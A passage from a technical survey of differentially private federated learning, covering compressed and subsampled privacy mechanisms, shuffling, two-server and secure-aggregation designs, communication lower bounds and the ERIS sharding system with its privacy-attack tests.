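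Better constants help when the number of clients is already large compared with d, but they are not enough for a cohort of 10,000 clients and a model with a million parameters.

### Hiding which coordinates each client sent

Until 2023 it was unclear how many bits clients had to send to get the much better accuracy of central differential privacy. Chen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Amplification via Compression*, answered the question with a method they call the coordinate-subsampled Gaussian mechanism:

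1. Each client computes Kashin's representation of its update and rounds each coefficient to +c or −c, as in SQKR. Here c is about 1/√d.
2. It tosses a biased coin for each coefficient and sends the rounded value with probability γ = b/d. The coins come from a seed that the client shares with the server.
3. For each coefficient, the server adds up the values it has received and divides by nγ, the expected number of contributors.
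4. The server adds Gaussian noise to every coefficient and releases the result. It keeps secret which clients contributed to which coefficients.

If each phone in the running example sends 10,000 bits, γ is 1%, and about 100 of the 10,000 phones contribute to each coefficient.

At first sight this is bad for privacy. With 100 contributors instead of 10,000, each contribution counts a hundred times as much. A phone affects 10,000 coefficients instead of a million, but each of them a hundred times as strongly, so the length of its total influence on the result is ten times what it would be if every phone had sent everything. If an observer knows which coefficients the phone sent, the server would need ten times as much noise for the same privacy, and the squared error from the noise would be a hundred times larger.

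An observer who does not know the selection is in a weaker position. For any given coefficient, there is only a 1% chance that the phone contributed at all. If releasing a coefficient is ε₁-differentially private for those who certainly contribute, then for someone who contributes with a secret probability γ the privacy loss is only

ln(1 + γ(e^ε₁ − 1)).

For ε₁ = 0.5 and γ = 1%, that is 0.0065. The loss per coefficient is nearly a hundred times smaller, which roughly cancels the hundredfold weight of each contribution, so the server needs about as much noise as it would without compression. Privacy researchers had long used this effect, called amplification by subsampling, for servers that pick a random subset of clients. Chen and colleagues applied it to the random choice of coordinates within each client's message.

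The cancellation fails if ε₁ is large. The noise on each coefficient must be large compared with a single contribution, or a phone would stand out whenever the coin flip made it send. The running example easily meets this condition, since one contribution changes the sum over all phones by about 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3.73.

For ε up to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error is the sum of d/(nb) from sampling and d/(n²ε²) from the noise. The two terms are equal when b = nε², and sending more bits than that hardly reduces the total. In the running example, they are equal at 10,000 bits per phone, where each is about 0.01. Each phone then uploads 1.25 kilobytes instead of 4 megabytes, and the server receives 12.5 megabytes in total instead of 40 gigabytes.

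The 0.01 is too optimistic as a forecast. Balle and Wang's exact condition gives 0.14 for the noise alone, so the constants and logarithms contribute a factor of 14. Adding the sampling error brings the total to 0.15 in the ideal case. A real system would do somewhat worse, because rounding every coefficient to ±c makes the vector longer than the original update, which requires more noise.

Clients cannot send far fewer bits and still match the accuracy of central differential privacy. Any unbiased method with b bits per client has an error of at least order d/(nb), even without privacy, so the clients together must send about n²ε² bits, up to logarithmic factors. Neither this bound nor the number of bits the method uses depends on d, so a model with a billion parameters needs no longer messages than one with a million, although its error is larger.

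To remove the last dependence on d, Chen and colleagues had to add a step for small cohorts, in which the server first restricts everyone to a random subset of about n²ε² coordinates. This step matters only when n²ε² is smaller than d, but then d/(n²ε²) is above 1, so a single round is again worse than answering zero.

The experiments used simulated vectors and involved no training. With 50 bits per client, the method was as accurate as the uncompressed Gaussian mechanism up to an ε of about 0.5, both for 500 coordinates (a tenfold compression) and for 5,000 (a hundredfold compression).

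Another approach uses the noise to save bits. In channel simulation, the client and the server use shared random numbers to create a noisy copy of the client's vector on the server, without the client ever sending the exact vector. A noisier copy takes fewer bits. *Scalable Discrete-to-Continuous Channel Simulation for Compression and Privacy* (2026) applies the idea to averages under central differential privacy and encodes up to 4,096 values together. Its method needed fewer bits per value than a standard channel simulation method across the tested range of ε, from 0.05 to 30.

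### Replacing the trusted server with a shuffler

The subsampled mechanism protects people only from those who see the released average. The server receives 10,000 rounded, noiseless coefficients from every phone and can link them to their owners. Secure aggregation cannot replace the server here, because its masks rule out individual sampling, and the number of bits it requires grows with n² instead of n.

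A shuffler fits better, because clients can send different coordinates as long as nobody can tell who sent which. Chen and colleagues built their second method from SQKR. Each client randomises one bit with a local ε₀ of about 1, attaches the bit's position and sends both through the shuffler. Mixing the message with those of n − 1 other clients reduces the privacy loss to roughly ε₀/√n (ignoring a logarithmic factor), or 0.01 in the running example.

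The average still has an error of about 100 after one such pass, so the clients repeat the process nε² times, which is 10,000 here, with fresh random positions each time. When each pass loses this little privacy, the total loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of passes, so the total ε rises a hundredfold, to 1. Averaging the 10,000 estimates divides the error by 10,000, from 100 to 0.01, which is the same order of magnitude as with a trusted server.

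Each message takes about 21 bits, one for the sign and 20 for the position, so a phone sends 210,000 bits in total. That is still very little, but the shuffler has to handle 100 million separate messages, and clients have to encrypt each one so that the shuffler cannot read it. If every message carries a 32-byte public key and a 16-byte authentication tag, as is common, each phone's upload grows to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

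Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model*, proved that the large number of messages is unavoidable. Any unbiased shuffle protocol with the optimal error requires at least about min(nε², d)/log n messages per client, which is over 1,000 in the running example. If each client may send only one message, the best possible squared error of the average at ε around 1 is of order

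d · n^(d/(d+2)) / n².

With a million coordinates, the exponent d/(d + 2) is nearly 1, and the expression comes to d/n, or 100. So a shuffler that handles one message per phone would leave the error at the same order as local privacy. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' simulation with 500 clients and 1,000 coordinates, a single pass through the shuffler brought no gain over local privacy once ε reached 0.8.

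One message is enough if ε is tiny. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation*, studied values of ε up to about √(log n/n), which is 0.03 for 10,000 clients. They showed that PrivUnit, which is optimal under local privacy, is not optimal after shuffling when the vectors have many coordinates. It is worse by a constant factor than a simpler method in which each client sends only Gaussian noise with some probability, and otherwise sends its own vector plus Gaussian noise. As n grows, the error of this simpler method approaches that of the central Gaussian mechanism, including the constants. At such a small ε, even central privacy would have an error of about 10 in the running example, so the result is mainly useful as a building block for many passes. Takagi and Liew did not try to save bits, and each message is a full vector.

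Shuffling also gives dishonest clients more power. A client that lies about its update can move an exact sum of vectors by a distance of at most 2. Asi and colleagues proved that in a large class of accurate protocols with a single shuffler, one client can move the sum by about √d/log(nd), or 43 in the running example. The shuffler can count a client's messages, but it can't detect whether they concern different coordinates or all change the same one.

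Separate shufflers for different coordinates would solve this problem, but each would need its own record of which clients have already sent something. For 100 million clients and a million coordinates, the records would grow from a few hundred megabytes to 12 terabytes.

### What "breaking the trilemma" means

The table compares the three cases for ε up to 1, without constants and logarithmic factors other than the cost of sending positions.

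| Trust model | Squared error | Bits per client | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: no trust in the server | d/(nε²) | 1 | 100 with 1 bit |
| Central: trusted server | d/(n²ε²) | nε² | 0.01 with 10,000 bits |
| Shuffled: trusted shuffler | d/(n²ε²) | nε² · log d | 0.01 with about 200,000 bits |

The "trilemma" in the title of the 2020 paper is the conflict between communication, privacy and accuracy. The paper breaks it only in the sense that, once the designers have decided whom to trust and how large ε may be, clients can compress their messages to the stated number of bits without increasing the order of the error. This was an advance because the known methods before 2020 that were both private and compressed had errors that grew with d² in much of the range.

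In each row, stronger privacy (a smaller ε) still increases the error, and no amount of bandwidth can prevent that. The trusted server's average is 10,000 times as accurate as the local one, and it takes 10,000 times as many bits because a more accurate average contains more information. The proofs concern one average of worst-case vectors, so they do not settle whether some general law prevents a method from combining strong privacy, high accuracy and low communication in actual training.

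### Splitting the trust between two servers

Apple researchers have since found a way to hide the selected coordinates without trusting any single server. *PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) assumes two servers, at least one of them honest. It builds on Prio, a 2017 system in which each client splits its vector between the servers, much as the hospitals did in Beguier and colleagues' method, and the servers combine only their totals.

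Prio on its own cannot benefit from sampling, because a client has to send random-looking values for every coordinate to hide which ones are zero. PREAMBLE avoids this with distributed point functions. The client gives each of two servers a short key, which the server expands into a full-length vector. The two vectors cancel everywhere except at the positions the client chose, and neither server can find these positions from its own key.

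Clients select whole blocks of consecutive coordinates because hiding each coordinate separately would require a lot of computation. In the researchers' benchmark, starting the pseudorandom generator from a new seed took 62 nanoseconds, while producing a short stretch of output from an existing seed took about 4. With blocks of a thousand coordinates or more, restarts are rare enough not to matter.

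For a model with eight million coordinates, 100,000 clients, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, PREAMBLE reduces the upload from 64 megabytes to about 1 megabyte. This raises the standard deviation of the error by about 10%, and so the squared error by 21%.

The number of coordinates a client has to send again doesn't depend on the size of the model. If the noise on the sum has standard deviation σ, sampling adds as much squared error as the noise when each client sends n/σ² coordinates. This is about 720 in the running example, and sending ten times as many, 7,200, reduces the squared error from sampling to a tenth of that from the noise.

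Sending whole blocks raises this number somewhat, because a block contributes more than a single coordinate and the noise has to be strong enough to hide it. The theory requires each client to send at least √(m · ln(1/δ))/σ blocks, up to a constant, where m is the number of blocks in the model. With blocks of 1,000 coordinates, the running example needs about 29 blocks per client. At 64 bits per coordinate, that is about 230 kilobytes, compared with 8 megabytes for the full vector in Prio. If the servers could see which blocks each client had sent, the same noise would give an ε about six times as large.

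PREAMBLE also limits the damage that dishonest clients can do. Each client attaches a cryptographic proof that it has filled no more than the permitted number of blocks and that its vector's norm is within the limit. The servers can check this proof without learning anything else. They still have to expand every client's keys to full length, so the method saves them bandwidth but not computation.

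A client in PREAMBLE can't simply toss a coin for each block, as in the 2023 method, because the number of chosen blocks would vary and the keys have room for only a fixed number. Asi and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, the client tosses coins and discards any surplus blocks. In the other, it divides the blocks into equal groups and picks one from each. Tossing coins gave a smaller error when clients could send more, partly because the methods for calculating privacy loss were more precise for coin tosses than for a fixed number of picks.

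That gap has since narrowed. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) aims to speed up such calculations for schemes in which each person contributes to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. It cites another 2026 analysis, which found that in nearly all settings, fixing the number of contributions gives slightly stronger privacy than deciding each one by coin toss, given the same Gaussian noise and average number of contributions.

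## Noise split among clients and summed in secret

PREAMBLE needs two servers that do not collude. With only one server, clients can use distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a small share of the noise to its update before secure aggregation. Kairouz and colleagues developed this into a complete method, the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism. Most of the method deals with fitting real-valued updates and noise into the whole-number arithmetic of secure aggregation.

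### Why ordinary Gaussian noise does not fit

Masks only work on integers that wrap around at some modulus R, while Gaussian noise takes real values. A client could add Gaussian noise and then round, but the usual privacy proof would no longer apply, because it covers the true sum plus a single Gaussian noise term. If 10,000 clients each round their own noisy numbers, the server receives the sum of the rounded numbers, which it could not have computed from the noisy total alone.

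The discrete Gaussian distribution produces only integers. The probability of an integer k is proportional to e^(−k²/2s²), where s is roughly the standard deviation. Adding a single draw to an integer total gives the same zCDP guarantee as adding continuous Gaussian noise with the same s. However, the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not quite a discrete Gaussian, unlike in the continuous case.

Kairouz and colleagues proved that this gap is negligible in practice. For two discrete Gaussians with s² = 3, the probability of any total differs from its ideal value by less than one part in a trillion, and the gap shrinks quickly as s grows. Earlier attempts either overlooked the gap or had all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret seed, which would let a single curious client subtract all of the noise.

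### One round of the mechanism

1. **Clip.** The client shortens its update to a length of at most S.
2. **Rotate.** It flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates and multiplies the result by a Hadamard matrix. The signs are public and the same for everyone. The length stays the same, but no coordinate is likely to be much larger than S/√d.
3. **Scale.** It divides each coordinate by a small grid step γ.
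4. **Round.** It rounds each coordinate at random to one of the two nearest integers, so that the result is correct on average.
5. **Add noise.** It adds a discrete Gaussian number to each coordinate, with standard deviation σ/(γ√n), where σ is the noise that the sum needs.
6. **Reduce.** It keeps only the remainder modulo R.
7. **Sum in secret.** The clients run secure aggregation, which gives the server the sum modulo R.
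8. **Undo.** The server reads values above R/2 as negative numbers, multiplies by γ and reverses the rotation.

Suppose γ = 0.000326 and R = 2¹⁸ = 262,144 in the running example. A typical coordinate of 0.001 becomes 3.07 after scaling, which usually rounds to 3. The client's noise has a standard deviation of about 116. If the client draws −118, the result is −115, and it passes 262,029 (−115 modulo R) to secure aggregation.

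This noise is almost 40 times as large as the coordinate it covers, but it would not protect the update on its own. Over a million coordinates, one client's share gives ρ = 360, a privacy guarantee far too weak to be useful. The 10,000 shares add up to noise 100 times as large as one share, which lowers ρ to 0.036.

The Hadamard matrix requires the number of coordinates to be a power of two, so clients have to pad their updates with zeros. A million coordinates become 1,048,576, but padding can nearly double the length. A Fourier transform works equally well and needs at most one extra coordinate.

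### How rounding increases the noise

Rounding can lengthen an update, and longer updates need more noise. In the worst case, rounding increases the length from S to S + γ√d. With γ = 0.001 in the running example, the length could double, which would require four times the noise variance.

So extreme a result is very unlikely, since the roundings would all have to go the wrong way. On average, rounding adds at most γ²d/4 to the squared length, or 0.25 in this example. Clients can therefore set a limit slightly above the average and repeat the rounding until the result stays below it. With the setting used in most of the experiments, the limit on the squared length is

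S² + γ²d/4 + γ(S + γ√d/2),

and each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least 39%. For γ = 0.001, the limit is 1.25 instead of 4. Discarding the longest results makes the rounding slightly biased, but in tests on handwritten characters, this bias did no visible harm. When bits were scarce, the limit could decide whether the model learned at all.

### How small the modulus can be

A smaller grid step reduces rounding error but makes the integers larger, so R has to grow. If R is too small, the sum wraps around. With R = 100, the server reads remainders from 51 to 99 as −49 to −1. A true sum of −13 arrives as 87, and the server recovers it. A true sum of 57 also arrives as a remainder between 51 and 99, so the server reads it as −43, an error of 100.

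Individual messages can wrap around any number of times, because only the final sum has to fit. The 2017 masking scheme made R large enough for the worst possible sum, which took 30 bits per coordinate in the running example. After the rotation, the coordinates of the sum are roughly Gaussian, so R only has to cover a few standard deviations. In the worst case, where all 10,000 updates are identical, a coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of about 10.7, including the noise.

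With a range of four standard deviations on each side, about 63 of the million coordinates wrap around, which adds 0.005 to the squared error of the average. With three standard deviations, wrapping adds 0.11, almost as much as the privacy noise, and with two it adds 0.83. The next table uses four standard deviations and shows, for each number of bits, the smallest grid step that fits and the resulting noise, excluding the error from wrap-around.

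| Bits per coordinate | Grid step γ | Noise variance compared with no rounding | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.013 | 41 times | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.0029 | 3.2 times | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.0013 | 1.45 times | 0.20 |
| 17 | 0.00066 | 1.11 times | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.00033 | 1.03 times | 0.14 |

At 18 bits per coordinate, the method nearly matches central noise, and the masked update takes 18 million bits instead of 30 million. At 13 bits, no grid step works, because a coarser grid requires more noise, which requires a larger range. If the updates point in unrelated directions instead of being identical, the sum is much smaller and the clients can use about one and a half fewer bits per coordinate.

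### Tests against central noise

Kairouz and colleagues first averaged random vectors and found that 16 bits per coordinate were enough to nearly match central Gaussian noise. They then trained three models, with user-level privacy and one pass over each client's data per round.

| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Parameters | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten characters (Federated EMNIST) | 3,400 | 100 | 1,018,174 | 1,500 |
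| Predicting the tags of Stack Overflow posts | 342,477 | 60 | 5,000,500 | 1,500 |
| Predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts | 342,477 | 100 | 4,050,748 | 1,600 |

With enough bits, all three models reached about the same accuracy as with central noise at the same ε. A small gap remained for handwritten characters at ε = 3, which the paper attributes to a less precise method of calculating the privacy loss. With only 12 bits per coordinate, the tag model failed to learn except at ε = 15, which gives weak privacy.

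They also trained the next-word model with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits, and it again did as well as with central noise. A noise multiplier of 0.07 gave about 25.2% accuracy but no meaningful privacy. An ε of about 10 required a noise multiplier of 0.5.

These values of ε hold only against people who do not know which clients took part in each round, such as the analysts who receive the model. The server knows, because it contacts the clients. In the run with 1,000 clients per round, an average user would take part in about five of 1,600 rounds. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, each of those five rounds adds 2 to ρ, so ε against the server is roughly 30 instead of 10. The weaker guarantee is more relevant, because the secret sum is meant to protect people from the server.

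### Other kinds of noise and another kind of mask

Before the discrete Gaussian, cpSGD (2018) used binomial noise, which is also designed for integers and is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. This number has a maximum, so an unlucky outcome can prove that a certain person took part. Binomial noise therefore does not satisfy zCDP, and designers cannot use the precise methods for adding up privacy loss over many rounds. The analysis of cpSGD also does not cover wrap-around.

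Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, points to two later alternatives whose sums keep the same form, which removes the small gap in the discrete Gaussian proof. Skellam noise is the difference between two Poisson-distributed random counts, and the sum of two Skellam numbers is also a Skellam number. In the Poisson binomial mechanism, a client uses its value to set a coin's probability of heads, tosses the coin a fixed number of times and reports the number of heads, instead of adding noise to the value.

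*Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* keeps the discrete Gaussian but replaces the pairwise masks with masks based on a problem called learning with errors. Each client adds As + e to its update, where A is a public random matrix, s is the client's short secret vector and e is a vector of small random errors. Anyone without s is believed to be unable to distinguish As + e from random numbers in a reasonable time, so the mask hides the update. The clients then need a resource-intensive secure sum only for their short secrets. The server multiplies the sum of the secrets by A and subtracts the result from the sum of the masked updates, which leaves the sum of the updates plus the sum of the errors. These errors also serve as the privacy noise.

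The guarantee is called computational differential privacy because it fails against an attacker who can solve the underlying computational problem. In tests, models reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε up to 2, and 70% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with ε up to 4, similar to results with a trusted server.

### The price of a secret sum

All these methods send at least one number for every coordinate, and additive noise also takes more bits as privacy gets stronger, because R has to make room for it. Under local privacy, the opposite is true: a smaller ε allows shorter messages. Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, asked how much of this cost is unavoidable. They proved that matching the accuracy of central noise takes about

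min(n²ε², d)

bits per client, up to logarithmic factors, if the estimate has to be unbiased. In this formula, ε stands for √(2ρ), which is 0.27 in the running example. With a trusted server, about nε² bits are enough.

The extra factor of n comes from the way masks work. A masked message can be any element of a fixed set, such as all lists of m integers below R, and the sum belongs to the same set. If each client sends b bits, the server receives nb bits but can read only the b bits of the sum. The lower bound follows in three steps:

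1. Any unbiased method that describes a vector of length up to S in b bits has a squared error of at least about S²d/b.
2. Central noise gives the average a squared error of S²d/(n²ε²).
3. To match this, the sum must contain about n²ε² bits, and so must every client's message.

A trusted server can collect the same n²ε² bits in n different pieces, because each client can send different coordinates. In a secret sum, all clients have to send the same coordinates, or at least the same combinations of them.

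A similar result applies to counting how many users hold each of many possible items. *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* (2022) shows that n users who each hold one of d items need to send on the order of n·log d bits each under secure aggregation, compared with log d without it. For 10,000 users and a million items, that is about 200,000 bits each instead of 20. The obvious method, in which each user sends a masked list with a single 1 in it, takes about 13 million bits each.

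### Adding up coordinates before sending them

Chen and colleagues also gave a method that reaches their bound when n²ε² is below d. Clients can compress their updates only with linear operations, for which compressing the sum gives the same result as summing the compressed updates. Picking each client's largest coordinates is not linear, but adding coordinates together is. The method goes like this:

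1. The server assigns each coordinate at random to one of many buckets and gives it a random sign. All clients use the same assignment.
2. For each bucket, the client adds up its coordinates with their signs. It does the same with several independent assignments, which gives m numbers in total.
3. The clients apply the discrete Gaussian mechanism to these m numbers instead of the d coordinates.
4. To estimate a coordinate, the server looks up its bucket in each assignment, multiplies the total by the coordinate's sign and averages the results.

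The other coordinates in a bucket add errors to the estimate, but their random signs make these errors average to zero. The squared error from compression is at most 2d/m times the squared length of the true average. When m is about n²ε², this is at most of the same order as the error from the noise.

If the true average has only s non-zero coordinates, clients can send about s·log d numbers, which is below the general bound. The server then searches for a sparse vector that fits the totals it received. The method requires a good guess of s in advance.

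### Where the savings begin

In the running example, n²ε² is 7.2 million, which is more than the million coordinates, so the method does not reduce communication. Chen and colleagues' bound for methods that may be biased still requires each client to send at least 1.4 million bits to reach an error of 0.14. The discrete Gaussian mechanism uses 18 million, so a better method might need fewer bits, but the number must grow with the size of the model under any method.

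Communication savings begin only when n²ε² is smaller than d. Under exactly the same condition, the squared error of one round, S²d/(n²ε²), exceeds S², so the server would make a smaller error if it ignored its clients and output zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they restrict their result to unbiased methods partly to rule out the zero output.

Training can still succeed under these conditions because it adds up many rounds. If the true average stays roughly the same, its contribution grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while independent noise grows only as the square root. If the clients in the running example spread their privacy budget over 100 rounds, each round gets a tenth of the original ε, and n²ε² falls from 7.2 million to 72,000. A client could then send about 72,000 numbers per round instead of a million. The noise alone would give a single round a squared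 error of about 14, but averaging over all 100 rounds would bring it back to 0.14. Compression would add an error of similar size.

Experiments confirm that models can learn from such noisy rounds. Chen and colleagues trained the handwritten-character model with 100 clients per round and a noise multiplier of 0.5. The squared error from the noise was 25 times the squared clipping length, yet the model reached 75.3% accuracy after 1,500 rounds, compared with 83.1% at a noise multiplier of 0.1. Compressing the clients' updates 50-fold lowered accuracy by no more than a percentage point. At 12 bits for each number sent, clients then used 0.24 bits per model parameter.

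For the next-word model with 1,000 clients per round, the results were as follows.

| Noise multiplier | Compression | Bits per number sent | Bits per parameter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 10 | 10 | 21.9% |
| 0.3 | 5-fold | 12 | 2.4 | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | None | 10 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 12 | 2.4 | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 12 | 1.2 | 20.7% |

The preprint highlights the last row, but the abstract of Chen and colleagues' conference version gives a more cautious figure of under 1.78 bits per parameter.

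The theory does not fully explain these savings. At a noise multiplier of 0.5, n²ε² is 4 million, about the same as the number of parameters, so the bound predicts almost no compression. But the bound applies to worst-case updates, and real updates contain considerable redundancy. Even without noise, clients could compress this model about fourfold within the loss of accuracy that Chen and colleagues allowed.

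Training a smaller model would also shorten the messages, but a character model with about 200,000 parameters was more than five percentage points less accurate than the million-parameter model compressed to the same size. Compression also makes larger cohorts practical. With 1,000 clients per round and 50-fold compression, the character model reached 80.1% at a noise multiplier of 0.5, compared with 75.3% for 100 clients without compression. This comparison favours the larger cohort, because each client takes part in ten times as many rounds and so loses more privacy.

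PREAMBLE, by Asi and colleagues, avoids the bound because different clients can send different blocks in secret. Sending k blocks of B coordinates each requires communication on the order of kB + kλ·log(d/B), where λ is the length of a cryptographic key.

### When some of the noise is missing

Kairouz and colleagues found that privacy weakens gradually as more phones drop out and their shares of the noise are lost. The server can add the missing noise before it passes the result on, but this does not protect clients from the server itself, which already has the sum.

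Colluding clients weaken privacy in the same way. They know their own noise and can reveal it to the server, which subtracts it, so only the noise from honest clients that stay to the end protects privacy. In the running example, the 2017 protocol can tolerate 3,333 colluding clients and 3,333 dropouts. With that many of both, a third of the noise variance is left, so ρ triples to 0.11 and ε rises from 1 to about 1.8.

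To guarantee ε = 1 even then, each client would have to add noise with three times the variance from the start. If all clients were honest and stayed online, the squared error would then be 0.42 instead of 0.14. Fake clients are a greater danger. If 9,900 of the 10,000 clients belonged to the server, the remaining noise would give ρ = 3.6, or ε of about 16.

Even without collusion, any participant that sees the sum can subtract its own noise. Heikkilä explains that the noise of the other N − 1 clients must then be sufficient on its own. The difference is negligible for 10,000 phones, but each of four hospitals would have to add a third more noise variance.

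### Several training steps per round

Hospitals and banks usually want to protect individual patients or customers instead of whole institutions. This makes it harder to split the noise among clients, because they have to use DP-SGD, which adds noise at every training step instead of once per update. One record can influence every step, so a simple bound on its effect on the update grows in proportion to the number of steps.

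Clients therefore had to either take one step per round and share the noise, which requires many rounds of communication, or take several steps per round and each add enough noise for local privacy, which lowers accuracy.

Heikkilä proved that, under certain conditions, clients can take several local steps per round and still split the noise among themselves. The algorithm stays the same, and the privacy calculation treats each local step as if the clients had added up their noise at that point, even though they communicate only at the end of the round.

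With a limited number of rounds, this raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on pictures of clothing and by about 4 points on both CIFAR-10 and income data. Existing convergence theory does not predict a benefit from extra local steps in private training, so it is unclear when the gains will carry over to other models. The analysis also assumes an ideal aggregator and honest clients.

### Noise and several servers

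Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, use several intermediate servers instead of masks. Each client adds Laplace noise to its gradient and splits the result into random shares for the servers, as in Prio. The servers send their totals to a main server, which reconstructs only the noisy sum. Total communication grows in proportion to the number of clients, but if one intermediate server fails, the others cannot recover the sum.

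Wei and colleagues report substantially higher accuracy than with local differential privacy alone. Secret sharing can produce this gain only if clients add less noise and rely on the secrecy of the sum, as in the discrete Gaussian mechanism. If each client still adds the full amount of local noise, accuracy doesn't improve, because the noisy gradients have the same sum whether or not anyone sees them individually.

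Laplace noise is also a poor fit for large models. It has to grow with the sum of the absolute values of an update's coordinates, while Gaussian noise depends only on the update's length. In the running example, an update of length 1 can have coordinates whose absolute values add up to 1,000.

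## Two designs that compress and protect at once

Clients can also divide an update by position, so that each of several parties sees only some of the coordinates, but sees those in full. *ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea and reports almost no loss of accuracy, less leakage and far less traffic. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) combines three older tools in a system called Clover. Clients send only their largest coordinates, split among three servers to hide them, and the servers add differential privacy noise.

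### How ERIS divides the work

ERIS has no central server. Some or all of the clients also act as aggregators, and a round with A aggregators goes like this:

1. Each client computes its gradient and subtracts a reference vector, which is a running estimate of its own recent gradients.
2. It keeps each coordinate of the difference with a small probability p and multiplies the ones it keeps by 1/p, so that the result is correct on average. This compression step is optional.
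3. It cuts the result into A pieces, called shards, and sends one to each aggregator. The assignment of coordinates to aggregators normally stays the same for the whole training run.
4. Each aggregator averages the shards it receives, adds back the average of the reference vectors for its coordinates, updates its part of the model and sends that part to all clients.
5. The clients put the parts together.

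The reference vector makes compression less harmful. As training converges, gradients change less from round to round, so the differences shrink and leaving most of them out causes smaller errors. Without compression, the new model is exactly what a central server would have computed.

Lost messages do little damage, because a missing shard only delays the update of its coordinates. In tests, accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the aggregators failed in each round, although training took longer.

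### What the leakage bound covers

Fenoglio and colleagues prove that the shards one aggregator receives from a client over T rounds reveal at most

d · T · (p/A) · C

bits about that client's data, measured as mutual information. The first factors count the coordinates that the aggregator sees, and C is the most that any one of them can reveal, given everything the aggregator has already seen in earlier shards. The proof assumes that aggregators are semi-honest, that C is finite and that clients choose the coordinates without looking at their data. Under the last assumption, the positions of the sent coordinates reveal nothing.

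Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of C. Fenoglio and colleagues estimated it for a network with 61,706 weights, trained for 250 rounds by 50 clients with 64 handwritten digits each. With 50 aggregators and one coordinate in 251 sent, an aggregator sees about 1,229 values from each client over the whole run. The most revealing value in their sample carried 0.52 bits, which gives a total of 636 bits per client. That is about ten bits per image, and membership inference needs only one bit per image.

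With sharding but no compression, the same calculation gives a bound of 160,000 bits. Ordinary file compression shrinks 64 such digits to roughly 85,000 bits, so this bound does not rule out an aggregator learning all of them.

Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that even the 636 bits are an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. The estimate treats the randomness in each coordinate as independent noise. But all coordinates of a gradient come from the same random batch of examples, so an observer who sees several coordinates may be able to cancel some of the noise.

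A bound on mutual information is also a weaker guarantee than differential privacy. Like the bound by Elkordy and colleagues for secure aggregation, it is an average over possible datasets, so it allows one person's record to leak completely if this happens rarely enough. Fenoglio and colleagues state that ERIS gives no (ε, δ) guarantee unless clients also add noise.

Splitting a gradient by position can leave the same information in every part. DistilBERT, one of the language models in their tests, has 768 input weights for every word in its vocabulary, and the gradients of these weights reveal which words a client used, as in the example by McMahan, Moore and colleagues. If 25 aggregators divide these gradients at random, each gets about 31 per word, so without compression every aggregator can identify all the words the client used. Strong compression would hide most of this, because an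 aggregator would rarely receive any of the gradients for a given word.

The theorem also does not cover the finished model. Every aggregator that is also a client receives the entire new model in each round, and the text attack by Shrikanth and colleagues required only that.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of aggregators that collude. There is no threshold below which they learn nothing, and if all collude, they see everything the client sent. Designers can compensate for c colluding aggregators by using c times as many in total, but this fails against one party that registers a large share of the clients.

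### Accuracy and attacks in the ERIS tests

Fenoglio and colleagues tested ERIS on image and text tasks with 10 to 50 clients. Each client had at most 128 training examples. Models memorise such small datasets, which makes membership inference easier. The attacker had to sort records into those used in training and those left out, but could skip the third it was least sure about. Random guessing would score 50%. The researchers scored news summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person.

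| Method | Film reviews: accuracy | Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Attack | News summaries: ROUGE-1 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 79.6% | 68.2% | 34.9% | 68.5% | 33.2 | 97.9% |
| Local differential privacy, ε = 10 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 19.0% | 63.4% | 26.0 | 52.0% |
| ERIS | 79.3% | 57.4% | 34.8% | 63.0% | 33.2 | 70.6% |
| ERIS, compressed | 79.1% | 56.3% | 34.7% | 60.5% | 32.8 | 69.6% |
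| Attack on the final model only | 79.7% | 55.6% | 34.9% | 58.9% | 33.2 | 60.5% |

ERIS matches the accuracy of federated averaging, and in the first two tasks an aggregator learns little more than anybody could learn from the final model. ERIS does not reduce what the final model itself leaks. With 415 examples per client on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 62.9%, but the attack succeeded 68.4% of the time on compressed ERIS and 67.9% on the final model alone. These success rates are averages over many records, and Aerni and colleagues showed that such averages can hide severe leakage for a few records.

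The reconstruction tests are harder to interpret. Fenoglio and colleagues ran the attack by Yue and colleagues on single CIFAR-10 images and measured LPIPS, which is higher for worse reconstructions. The score rose from 0.19 without a defence to 0.46 with two aggregators and 0.55 with eight, close to the 0.57 for random gradients. When clients instead pruned 90% of the gradient entries, the score was only 0.23, even though the attacker had just a tenth of the gradient, compared with half in the two-aggregator test.

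Two older attacks failed almost completely once a tenth of the entries were missing. For a handwritten digit, the remaining entries would still give the attacker about 55,000 equations for 784 unknown pixels. The most likely explanation is that the researchers did not adapt these attacks to the missing entries. An aggregator knows which entries it holds and could compare only those.

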